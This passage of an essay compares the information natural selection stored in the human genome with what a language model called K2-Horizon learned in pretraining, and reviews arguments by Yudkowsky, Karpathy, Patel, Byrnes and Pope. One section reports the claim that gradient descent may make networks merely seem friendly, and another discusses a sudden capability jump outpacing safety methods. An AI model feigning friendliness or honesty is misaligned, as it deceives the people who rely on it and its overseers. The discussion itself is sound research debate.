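With 220 to 332 million functional sites, MacKay's √G comes to 15,000 to 18,000 bits per generation, and 460 to 570 MB in total. At 2 bits per site, the functional genome could hold only about an eighth of that total. It would be full after 2√G generations, or roughly 30,000 to 36,000, and storage would then be the limit. Even the slower rate of 600 bits per generation would give 19 MB, and Hledík and colleagues doubt that real species have sustained that rate.

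A tighter limit comes from how little of the functional genome has changed. With one copying error per 10⁸ bases per generation, a site without selection has a probability q of about 0.25% of changing in 250,000 generations. Functional sites change less often than that. Recording which sites changed, and to which nucleotide, therefore takes at most

h(q) + q log₂ 3 ≈ 0.029 bits per site

where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability q. For all the functional sites, this is 6.4 to 9.7 million bits, or 0.8 to 1.2 MB. Anyone with the common ancestor's genome could reconstruct the functional human sequence from a file of that size, so the sequence can't have gained more information about its environment than the file holds. Spread over 250,000 generations, the limit is 26 to 39 bits per generation.

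This calculation leaves out insertions, deletions and duplications. Tripling the mutation rate would raise the limit to 2 or 3 MB. Hledík and colleagues also point out that DNA without detectable selection could hold a lot of information spread thinly over many sites. Including every site in the genome gives a limit of about 11 MB, still far below the model's total.

### What the model drew from its text

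With the corrected Chinchilla values and K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens, the prequential estimate is

2,085 × (1.51 × 10¹³)^0.634 × 0.366/0.634 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ nats

or 3.9 × 10¹¹ bits. That is 49 GB, about 1 bit per parameter. The average step adds about 870,000 bits, and the last steps add about 550,000 each.

K2-Horizon's text was much easier to predict than Chinchilla's, so the Chinchilla law may not describe K2-Horizon well. After 7 trillion tokens, K2-Horizon's loss was 0.88 nats (1.3 bits) per token, compared with an average of 2.9 bits over Chinchilla's whole run. Part of the difference may come from text written by other models, which makes up about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's training corpus.

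The model's own losses provide a partial check. The team changed the data mixture after the first 7 trillion tokens. The loss on the new mixture started at 1.10 nats, fell to 1.01 after 50,000 steps and ended at 0.98 after 240,000. If the loss never rose and its fall kept slowing, the area between the loss curve and the final loss in this phase is between 9 and 40 GB. The Chinchilla law gives 30 GB for the first phase, so the total could be as high as 70 GB.

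The early losses matter most for this estimate, because the law puts 46% of the area in the first tenth of training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), which also uses this area to estimate a model's description length, therefore measures the loss in blocks of data that start small and grow exponentially. The K2-Horizon team has published its training logs, so anyone could make the same measurement for this model.

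The true figure could also be lower than 49 GB. Finzi and colleagues found that prequential estimates are usually larger than requential ones. If this estimate is five times too large, K2-Horizon learned about 10 GB.

All of these figures are small compared with the amount of text. The vocabulary has 250,624 tokens, so each token takes 17.9 bits to write down, and the model was trained on 34 TB in all. Judging by the losses at the end of each phase, at least 2.5 TB of that was new to the model. The central estimate of 49 GB is about 2% of the new information and about 30% of the model's capacity at 3.5 bits per parameter. Even 70 GB would fit within the lowest estimate of capacity, so storage does not seem to have limited what this model learned.

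### How improbable each result is

For the lineage, the baseline is 250,000 generations of mutation without selection, starting from the common ancestor, and the score is fitness in the environments where people live. The file of changes again sets an upper limit, because the surprisal of arriving at exactly the human functional sequence is at most 0.8 to 1.2 MB. Other sequences would be just as fit, so the selected information is lower.

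Much of it may come from preserving what the ancestor already had. Without selection, mutation would have changed 550,000 to 830,000 functional sites. The surprisal of none of them changing is 100 to 150 kB. New adaptations probably add less. A particular new nucleotide at a particular site has a surprisal of about 10 bits. At Haldane's rate of one substitution every 300 generations, the lineage would have made about 830 such changes, for a total of about 1 kB.

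The only available estimate for the model is extrapolated from Pythia 31M, for which Scherlis and Belrose found about 39 bits per parameter. At that rate, K2-Horizon would have 1.8 TB of selected information. The Pythia figure is itself likely an overestimate. Even if it were accurate, 1.8 TB would probably be too high, because Scherlis and Belrose found that the number of bits rises during training, and Pythia was trained on about 10,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 40 for K2-Horizon. If the baseline instead treats all possible 16-bit weight files as equally likely, selected information can't exceed the file size of 758 GB.

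A lower limit on the selected information follows from an argument in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021). Someone could draw random networks from a pseudorandom generator until one predicted text as well as K2-Horizon, then describe that network by the seed and the number of draws. Writing down the number of draws would almost never take more than 10 bits beyond the selected information. The selected information therefore can't be much smaller than the shortest description of some such network.

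Nobody knows how short such a description could be, but it would have to include many arbitrary facts, which don't compress. One megabyte, about the length of a long novel, is very unlikely to be enough. The model therefore almost certainly has more selected information than the lineage has accumulated since the split, although the two scores measure unrelated things.

### Operations, lives and the evolution anchor

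Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter used to process that token. For K2-Horizon's pretraining, that is 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The lineage's effort is much harder to estimate. Suppose a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. In 25 years it performs about 8 × 10²³ operations, within a factor of three of the number used to pretrain K2-Horizon. An effective population of 10,000 over 250,000 generations makes 2.5 billion lives, or about 2 × 10³³ operations.

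In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made a larger estimate of this kind for a report on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra estimated that about 10¹⁶ seconds had passed since the first animals with neurons appeared, and that all their brains together performed 10²⁵ operations per second. The product, 10⁴¹ operations, became known as the evolution anchor. Epoch AI describes it as one of the report's six hypotheses about how much computation it took to "train" the human brain. Another, the lifetime anchor, counts only the computation one brain performs as it matures.

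Cotra treated the evolution anchor as an upper limit on the computation needed. K2-Horizon's pretraining used about one part in 5 × 10¹⁶ of that computation. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) objects that the anchor could be too low by many orders of magnitude, because repeating evolution on a computer would also mean simulating the animals' surroundings. The main forecast in Cotra's report centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the current AI boom but says this date no longer seems plausible.

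These operations cannot be converted into bits. Plants have adapted to their environments without any neurons, so by Cotra's count their evolution took no computation. An animal's brain uses its operations to find food and avoid predators, and they affect the gene pool only through how many offspring the animal leaves.

Training has no fixed rate either. The K2-Horizon team trained two smaller models on the same 22 trillion tokens. One uses all of its 32 billion main parameters for every token and took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The other is a mixture of experts and took about 0.6 × 10²⁴. Their losses stayed close throughout, and at the end of pretraining the mixture of experts trailed by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard tests. The model with 32 billion parameters also took about twice as many operations as the larger model with 379 billion.

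When the loss jumped suddenly during the largest model's pretraining, the team often resumed from a saved copy. It rewound the run past the latest copy 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. Each discarded step used as much computation as any other but contributed nothing to the final weights.

### Other places to start and stop

Counting evolution from the first cells leaves both storage rows unchanged. The limit on transmitted information rises from about 1 MB to the 55 to 83 MB of the functional genome, because no ancestor's genome is subtracted. The rate of selection hardly matters over such a long time. At 1 bit per generation, filling the functional genome takes 440 to 660 million generations, which is less than two million years for cells that divide once a day.

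The model still has far more transmitted information. Even the whole human genome, at 780 MB, is smaller than the lowest estimate of what K2-Horizon learned. But evolution has produced many other species. About 120 to 1,300 genomes, each with as much functional DNA as ours and sharing none of it, could hold 10 to 70 GB. Real species share much of their functional DNA, so it would take more of them.

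Estimates of selected information become too uncertain to tell whether the genome or the model has more. Measured against random DNA, the human genome could have up to 83 MB. The model probably has more, but the shortest description of an equally good network might conceivably be that small.

The choice of endpoint matters for the model too. After pretraining, K2-Horizon trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The prequential estimate for this text is about 19 GB if the loss fell linearly during each stage, and less if most of the fall came early.

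Crediting the model with the human text it learned from increases the effort but adds no bits, because the transmitted information already includes whatever the weights retained from that text. If a million people wrote the text and each writer's life took 8 × 10²³ operations, the total effort rises to about 10³⁰ operations. If the evolution that produced the writers also counts, the model's effort includes all of the lineage's, and the comparison in the last row of the table reverses.

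If the model gets credit for human culture, it seems fair to include what a person learns in a lifetime in the human column. Bernstein and Yue cite two estimates of how much that is. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer put the functional content of human memory at around 10⁹ bits, or 125 MB, which is more than the functional genome but far less than K2-Horizon learned. The other estimate, from counting synapses, is about 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 TB, which is 16 times the size of the model's file. Cognitive scientists have criticized the synapse count because it does not depend on how the brain stores information.

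## The arguments over which process optimized harder

K2-Horizon's pretraining transmitted far more information than selection did in the human lineage, but took far less effort. Writers who compare the two processes seldom say which quantity they mean. Their figures are mostly sound, and their mistakes usually come from inferring what brains or networks must be like from a figure.

### More bits and simpler solutions

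In 2022 the writer Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky to explain how natural selection differs from gradient descent. Yudkowsky replied that it was "about the size of the information bottleneck". The human genome takes up 750 MB. He supposed that 90% of it is junk and that a tenth of the rest describes how to wire the brain. That leaves 7.5 MB for about 100 trillion synapses, or one bit for every 1.7 million synapses. An adult brain holds much more information because its wiring keeps changing as a person moves, looks around and learns to read. But anything innate has to fit into the 7.5 MB. Innate information also accumulates slowly, since even a fairly good mutation needs hundreds or thousands of generations to spread through a species.

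Yudkowsky counts only the stored information that affects function. His estimate of 75 MB for the whole functional genome is within the 55 to 83 MB that studies of purifying selection support, but the tenth he assigns to brain wiring is a guess.

He used the bottleneck to explain sympathy. An animal that gains from doing favours needs to know what others like. If its brain already predicts others by imagining itself in their place, a few extra circuits can make it feel some of what it imagines. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the same reasoning to honesty. Selection could not encode a complete guide to lying in the genome, and our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Genes that made them care about honesty were a simpler solution. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of separate conversational patterns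 in a network, so the supplement predicts that it will find other ways to make the network seem friendly.

This argument combines a claim about quantity with a claim about simplicity. The claim about quantity is right for pretraining, but the supplement's evidence for it is weak because it counts the gradient values computed for each batch of text rather than the information that the weights keep. Even measured by the information kept, a pretraining step transmits thousands of times as much as a generation of selection did in the human lineage. The argument does not apply to outcome-based reinforcement learning, where a graded attempt provides at most one bit.

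A small genome isn't enough to support the claim about simplicity, because it rules out only innate traits that take more bits to describe than it holds. A written guide to lying would easily fit in 7.5 MB, which is as much text as seven or eight long novels. The slow rate of selection sets a tighter limit, at least for recent traits. The functional genome has gained at most about 1.2 MB since the split from chimpanzees. If a tenth of that went to brain wiring, the wiring gained at most 120 kB. If the whole genome gained one bit per generation, the same tenth would be only 3 kB.

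Even with so little room in the genome, the conclusion holds only if genes that produce real friends take fewer bits than genes that produce a good learner who works out when friendship is useful, and nobody has made that comparison. People learn from experience when they can get away with a lie, without any genetic guide. According to the supplement, lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. Lions also have to grow their brains from a small genome, so the bottleneck can be only one of several causes of human friendship.

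Experiments on networks partly support the idea that scarce storage favours general rules. The small language models that Morris and colleagues trained began to generalize once the training data exceeded their capacity. But some of Song and Ye's networks learned the general rule even though they had room to memorize every answer.

The supplement also offers a "wild guess" about why the language models of 2024 seemed shallower than people. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 126 layers with about four sequential operations in each, so it can take at most about 500 successive steps before producing a token. The guess is that such a model consists largely of memorized, fairly shallow patterns, which it could learn in great numbers because gradient descent writes so many bits. However, the 500-step limit depends on the number of layers rather than the number of bits. A network with the same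 number of weits spread over twice as many layers would have the same file size but could perform longer chains of computation. Models can also take more steps by writing out their reasoning, and the supplement already describes the models of 2025 as less shallow.

One reader of the 2022 exchange asked whether the 7.5 MB corresponds to a network's parameters or to the Python code that trains it. The answer can reverse the comparison, because a training program of 5,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, takes only about 0.2 MB. Engineers would then be specifying their designs with less information than evolution does, and the brain's counterpart to the weights would be its synapses, which depend heavily on experience. Neither the program nor the genome is complete by itself, since the program relies on large software libraries and the genome needs a living cell to read it.

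### Evolution as pretraining

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that animals start life with a great deal built in. His example was the zebra, which can run within minutes of its birth. He called pretraining "crappy evolution". It is the practical way to give a network a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

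In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman states the analogy more strongly, claiming that evolution compressed our ancestors' sensory experience into DNA as pretraining compresses text into weights. On this view, the counterpart of human learning is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

An ancestor's experience could affect the gene pool only through how many descendants that ancestor left, so nearly all of its detail was lost, and "compressed" is misleading here. Gradient descent, by contrast, computes a correction from every token.

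Patel objected to Karpathy's analogy because a model's weights are like a finished brain, while a sperm and an egg contain no brain and 3 gigabytes of DNA can't list every synapse. (That figure allows one byte per base. At 2 bits per base, the genome is about a quarter as large, which strengthens the objection.) Karpathy agreed that DNA does not store the brain's weights and that learning within a lifetime partly shapes the brain. He also distinguished the facts that pretraining puts into a network from the circuits it builds for general skills such as in-context learning. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the circuits. His analogy is therefore about the role that evolution and pretraining play in preparing a learner, and it doesn't depend on the number of bits.

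In the interview, Patel also compared training with prompt reading by storage size, which does not measure how much a model learns. He divided the size of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters by its 15 trillion training tokens and got 0.07 bits per token. When the model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, which is 35 million times as much. Patel wondered whether this difference explains why models seem most intelligent when they work from their input. But the model computes those 320 kilobytes from the text and its fixed weights, so each token adds no more information than the token itself contains, which is under 20 bits. Counting information instead of storage for the prompt reduces the ratio from 35 million to less than 300.

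Data requirements provide a harder test of the analogy. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel rejects the common reply that evolution was our pretraining and that the comparison therefore leaves out most of the human data. He argues that the genome is far too small to hold pretrained parameters, since leading models take up terabytes. He thinks a closer analogy is that evolution found good hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers) and loss functions, while experience trains the parameters.

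The human genome is too small for people to inherit what a model learns in pretraining. What K2-Horizon learned from its text would fill the functional part of the genome at least a hundred times over. But evolution could still explain why people need so little data, because a few inherited bits can replace a lot of experience. An animal that inherits 9 useful bits can skip the roughly 500 trials it might need to find them by guessing, some of which might have killed it.

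Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suggested in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that such bits might be in reward and loss functions, which set what each part of the brain learns and when. His hunch was that evolution built much of its complexity into these functions. In the same conversation, Patel pointed out that a reward function can be a single line of Python. A thousand such lines, at 40 characters each, would take 40 kB.

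Marblestone uses the fear of spiders as an example, drawing on the work of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. An innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from everything the person knows, and eventually the word "spider" alone can trigger it. The genome needs to specify only a crude detector and a way to train the predictor. Surveys of mouse brains have found many more specialized cell types in the regions that would supply these innate responses than in the cortex. That fits Marblestone's account, but the number of cell types is only loose evidence of how many bits of DNA describe rewards.

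Patel has another reason to doubt that missing background knowledge explains the whole gap. Pretrained models still need a great deal of data for each additional skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without help from a hundred professors. Similarly, according to Ojha in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever thinks evolution can explain vision and locomotion, but not how quickly people learn mathematics or programming. Programming is too new for selection to have given people knowledge of it, but selection could still have produced a way of learning that works on new subjects.

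To measure how much people rely on prior knowledge, Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game in 2018 so that players could no longer recognize its objects. The time players took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20. Prior knowledge therefore accounts for much of human speed at such games, but the experiment can't separate what players inherited from what they learned in childhood.

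Brain size is another possible explanation, because larger models need less data to reach the same loss. Under the Chinchilla law one can calculate the largest possible saving. Take a model whose size and training text make the best use of its computation. With unlimited parameters, the text it needs for the same loss falls by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The original exponents give a factor of about 8.5, and the corrected ones give about 7. Patel puts the factor at about 10 and compares it with a human advantage of thousands to millions. If the law holds that far beyond the models it describes, size explains only a small part of the gap.

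Karpathy's later essay *The space of minds* argues that animals face more "optimization pressure" towards general intelligence than language models do, because an animal that fails at any task may die. He doesn't quantify this pressure in bits, but selected information is the closest measure to what he describes. Suppose there are 100 independent tasks, and a draw from the baseline passes each with probability 1/2. Passing all 100 then takes 100 bits of selected information, while passing at least 90 takes only 56. Requiring success on every task therefore selects for a much rarer configuration than requiring a good average.

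Selection is rarely that strict, since most harmful variants reduce fitness only slightly. A death also provides very little information about which task the animal failed. Animals may therefore face a more demanding standard than language models do while receiving much less information about how to meet it.

### What evolution adjusts

Byrnes rejects the analogy between evolution and gradient descent. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train a network. Training then corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the engineers' work corresponds to evolution.

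| | Counterpart of the genome | Counterpart of lifetime learning | Counterpart of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman | Trained weights | In-context learning | Gradient descent |
| Byrnes | Training code | Training | Engineers |
| Patel | Hyperparameters and loss functions | Training | The search for good settings |

In comparisons of stored information, the choice between a model's weights and its training program as the counterpart to the genome usually determines the result. Yudkowsky's estimate of 7.5 MB for brain wiring is about 100,000 times smaller than K2-Horizon's weights but about 40 times larger than a 0.2 MB training program.

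In support of his version, Byrnes argues that automated search suits algorithms that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run but works by fairly simple principles. He therefore expects people to design the learning algorithms of future AI themselves and to leave only a few adjustable settings to automated search.

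Critics replied that automated search had already discovered learning rules. In one such case, a search had found a loss function for reinforcement learning. Byrnes calculated that this function contained at most 104 bits, while people had written the thousands of lines of code around it. The critics' stronger example is GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which could learn a new task from a few examples in its input using a procedure that no engineer had written. Byrnes doubts that general intelligence needs this kind of learning, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Still, a trained network's weights can contain a method of learning as well as facts, so neither Byrnes's version nor Buckman's fits perfectly.

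In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope addresses the prediction that AI abilities will one day jump suddenly across many subjects while methods for keeping AI safe fail to keep up. People who predict this often cite human history, in which culture and technology took off long after the brain had evolved. Pope thinks this happened because nearly everything an animal learns in its lifetime disappears when it dies, and selection then changes the gene pool only slightly. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture could advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

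Pope measures "optimization power" by counting brain updates, but that count measures effort. To get a rate of progress from it, he has to assume that one brain update gains at least as much as one generation of selection. A rough count of information gives a similar answer without that assumption. Landauer estimated that human memory holds 10⁹ bits. If people pass on a ten-thousandth of that, which is Pope's guess, culture transmits 100,000 bits per person. Selection added between 0.3 and 39 bits per generation to the human lineage, so culture would be about 2,600 to 330,000 times faster.

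Pope's conclusion about AI depends on where developers use their computation. Brains made a billion updates for every step evolution took, while developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. Developers also start each new model from random weights, which discards what the previous one learned, but Pope replies that each new model uses several times as much computation as the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier runs together come to 1/10 + 1/100 + …, or about 11% of the latest one, so reusing them perfectly would save little. Pope accepts that progress could become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research, but argues that human evolution is no guide to how that would go.

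Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated learners of the kind Pope describes. A network's starting weights served as its genotype. Each network trained by gradient descent, and its performance afterwards determined its chance of becoming a parent. Its offspring received its weights from before that training, plus random noise, so nothing it learned could pass to them directly.

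In one task a network had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent alone and an ordinary genetic algorithm both produced networks that lasted all 1,000. After 2,000 generations of the combined procedure, its networks lasted 5.3 steps on average before training, slightly fewer than the 6.9 of an untrained network. But in randomly chosen situations, their choices to move left or right matched those of the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

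In the other task, networks learned facts such as that a canary can fly. Evolution again did not improve their performance at the start, but it made them learn faster. A network that had not evolved needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required loss, and one that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

Selection could have transmitted at most about 3.3 kB of information about the task. Choosing a parent from 100 networks supplies at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so 4,000 generations supply at most about 26,600 bits. Each generation trained 100 networks for 100 passes each, so evolution used 40 million passes through the data to save about 1,450. That fits both Pope's view that evolution is wasteful and the idea that a small inheritance can save a lot of learning.

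It is less clear that selection caused the improvement. In each generation, mutation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights. Without selection, 4,000 generations of this noise would spread the weights to a standard deviation of about 0.63, ten times as wide as at the start. The size of the starting weights strongly affects gradient descent, so larger weights might account for some of the faster learning. Midler and Pan Vazquez compared their evolved networks with ones that had not evolved, but not with a lineage that mutated without selection, which would have been the most informative baseline. They also tested the networks on the task for which they had evolved, so we can learn little from the result about whether evolution can prepare a learner for something as new as programming.

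### Mutation as noisy gradient descent

A simple form of mutation and selection can follow almost the same path as gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a single network. At each step, their procedure adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ², and calculates the resulting change in loss, ΔU. It keeps the mutation with probability

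min(1, e^(−βΔU))

and otherwise restores the old weights. Improvements always stay, and harmful mutations stay less often the more harm they do. The constant β sets how strict the rule is. If the mutations are small enough, the weights x change according to

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U(x) + noise

The noise averages out over many runs from the same starting weights, leaving gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The strictest rule rejects every mutation that raises the loss. Under that rule, the average movement still follows the gradient downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the gradient is.

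The proof works because a small mutation ε changes the loss by about ε·∇U, so only the part of the mutation along the gradient affects whether the mutation is kept. The rule removes more of the uphill mutations than of the downhill ones, so the surviving mutations point downhill on average. Their sideways parts are equally likely to point either way, so they average out.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks that had to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 runs closely followed gradient descent. For one with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs had almost the same weights as the network trained by gradient descent. The match got worse as the mutations got larger, and very large mutations stopped the network from learning in a reasonable time.

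These conditions leave out much of biology. The theorem covers one network with a fixed architecture, and Whitelam and colleagues say that it does not extend to populations whose members exchange information or to mutations that change a network's structure. Recombination exchanges information between members of a population, and mutations that alter development are somewhat like changes to a network's structure. A species also has only one history, so its genome can't be averaged over a thousand independent runs.

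Even where the theorem holds, each decision to keep or reject a mutation gives at most one bit of information about the loss, while each gradient gives the slope for every weight. Under the strictest rule, the average mutation step moves σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, in the useful direction. The random part of the step has a typical length of σ√(N/2), where N is the number of weights. For the network with 7,489 parameters, the random part is about 150 times as long as the useful part.

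Averaging over T trials shrinks the random part by a factor of √T. The two parts become equal when

T = πN

It takes about 23,500 trials to estimate even this roughly which direction reduces the small network's loss. For a network with K2-Horizon's 379 billion parameters, it would take more than a trillion trials, whereas gradient descent needs one gradient computation.

The path of the weights doesn't determine the information counts, because transmitted information depends on which other datasets were possible and selected information depends on the baseline. Whitelam and colleagues' equation includes neither the other possible datasets nor the baseline, so two processes can obey it and have different counts. Processes with the same counts can also work in entirely different ways.

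### Where the parties differ

Although these writers disagree about other things, none of them thinks the genome lists the brain's synapses, and none disputes that pretraining puts more information into a network than selection puts into a genome over a similar number of steps.

Buckman and Byrnes disagree about what will produce the learning methods of future AI, and agreeing on file sizes would not settle this. Byrnes expects engineers to write these methods, whereas Buckman's analogy implies that gradient descent already produces them in the form of in-context learning. One way to test the two views is to measure how much a model's ability to learn new tasks depends on its code and how much on its weights.

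Karpathy, Patel, Marblestone and Sutskever disagree about how much of people's ability to learn from little data comes from a few megabytes of inherited instructions. The experiment by Midler and Pan Vazquez suggests a way to find out. Researchers could evolve starting weights or reward functions of a limited size and then measure how much data the resulting networks need to learn tasks that none of their ancestors faced. Lineages that mutate without selection would be the control.

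Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether a shortage of bits explains why people care about honesty and friendship for their own sake. Settling this would require showing that real concern for others takes less DNA to specify than the ability to judge when to fake it. Nobody knows how to measure either, because biologists can't yet tell from a genome what motives it produces.

The dispute over a sudden jump in AI abilities depends on how strongly evolution and AI training each optimize. Pope's opponents need to identify something in AI development that loses as much learning as death does, or give a reason to expect a jump that does not rely on human evolution.
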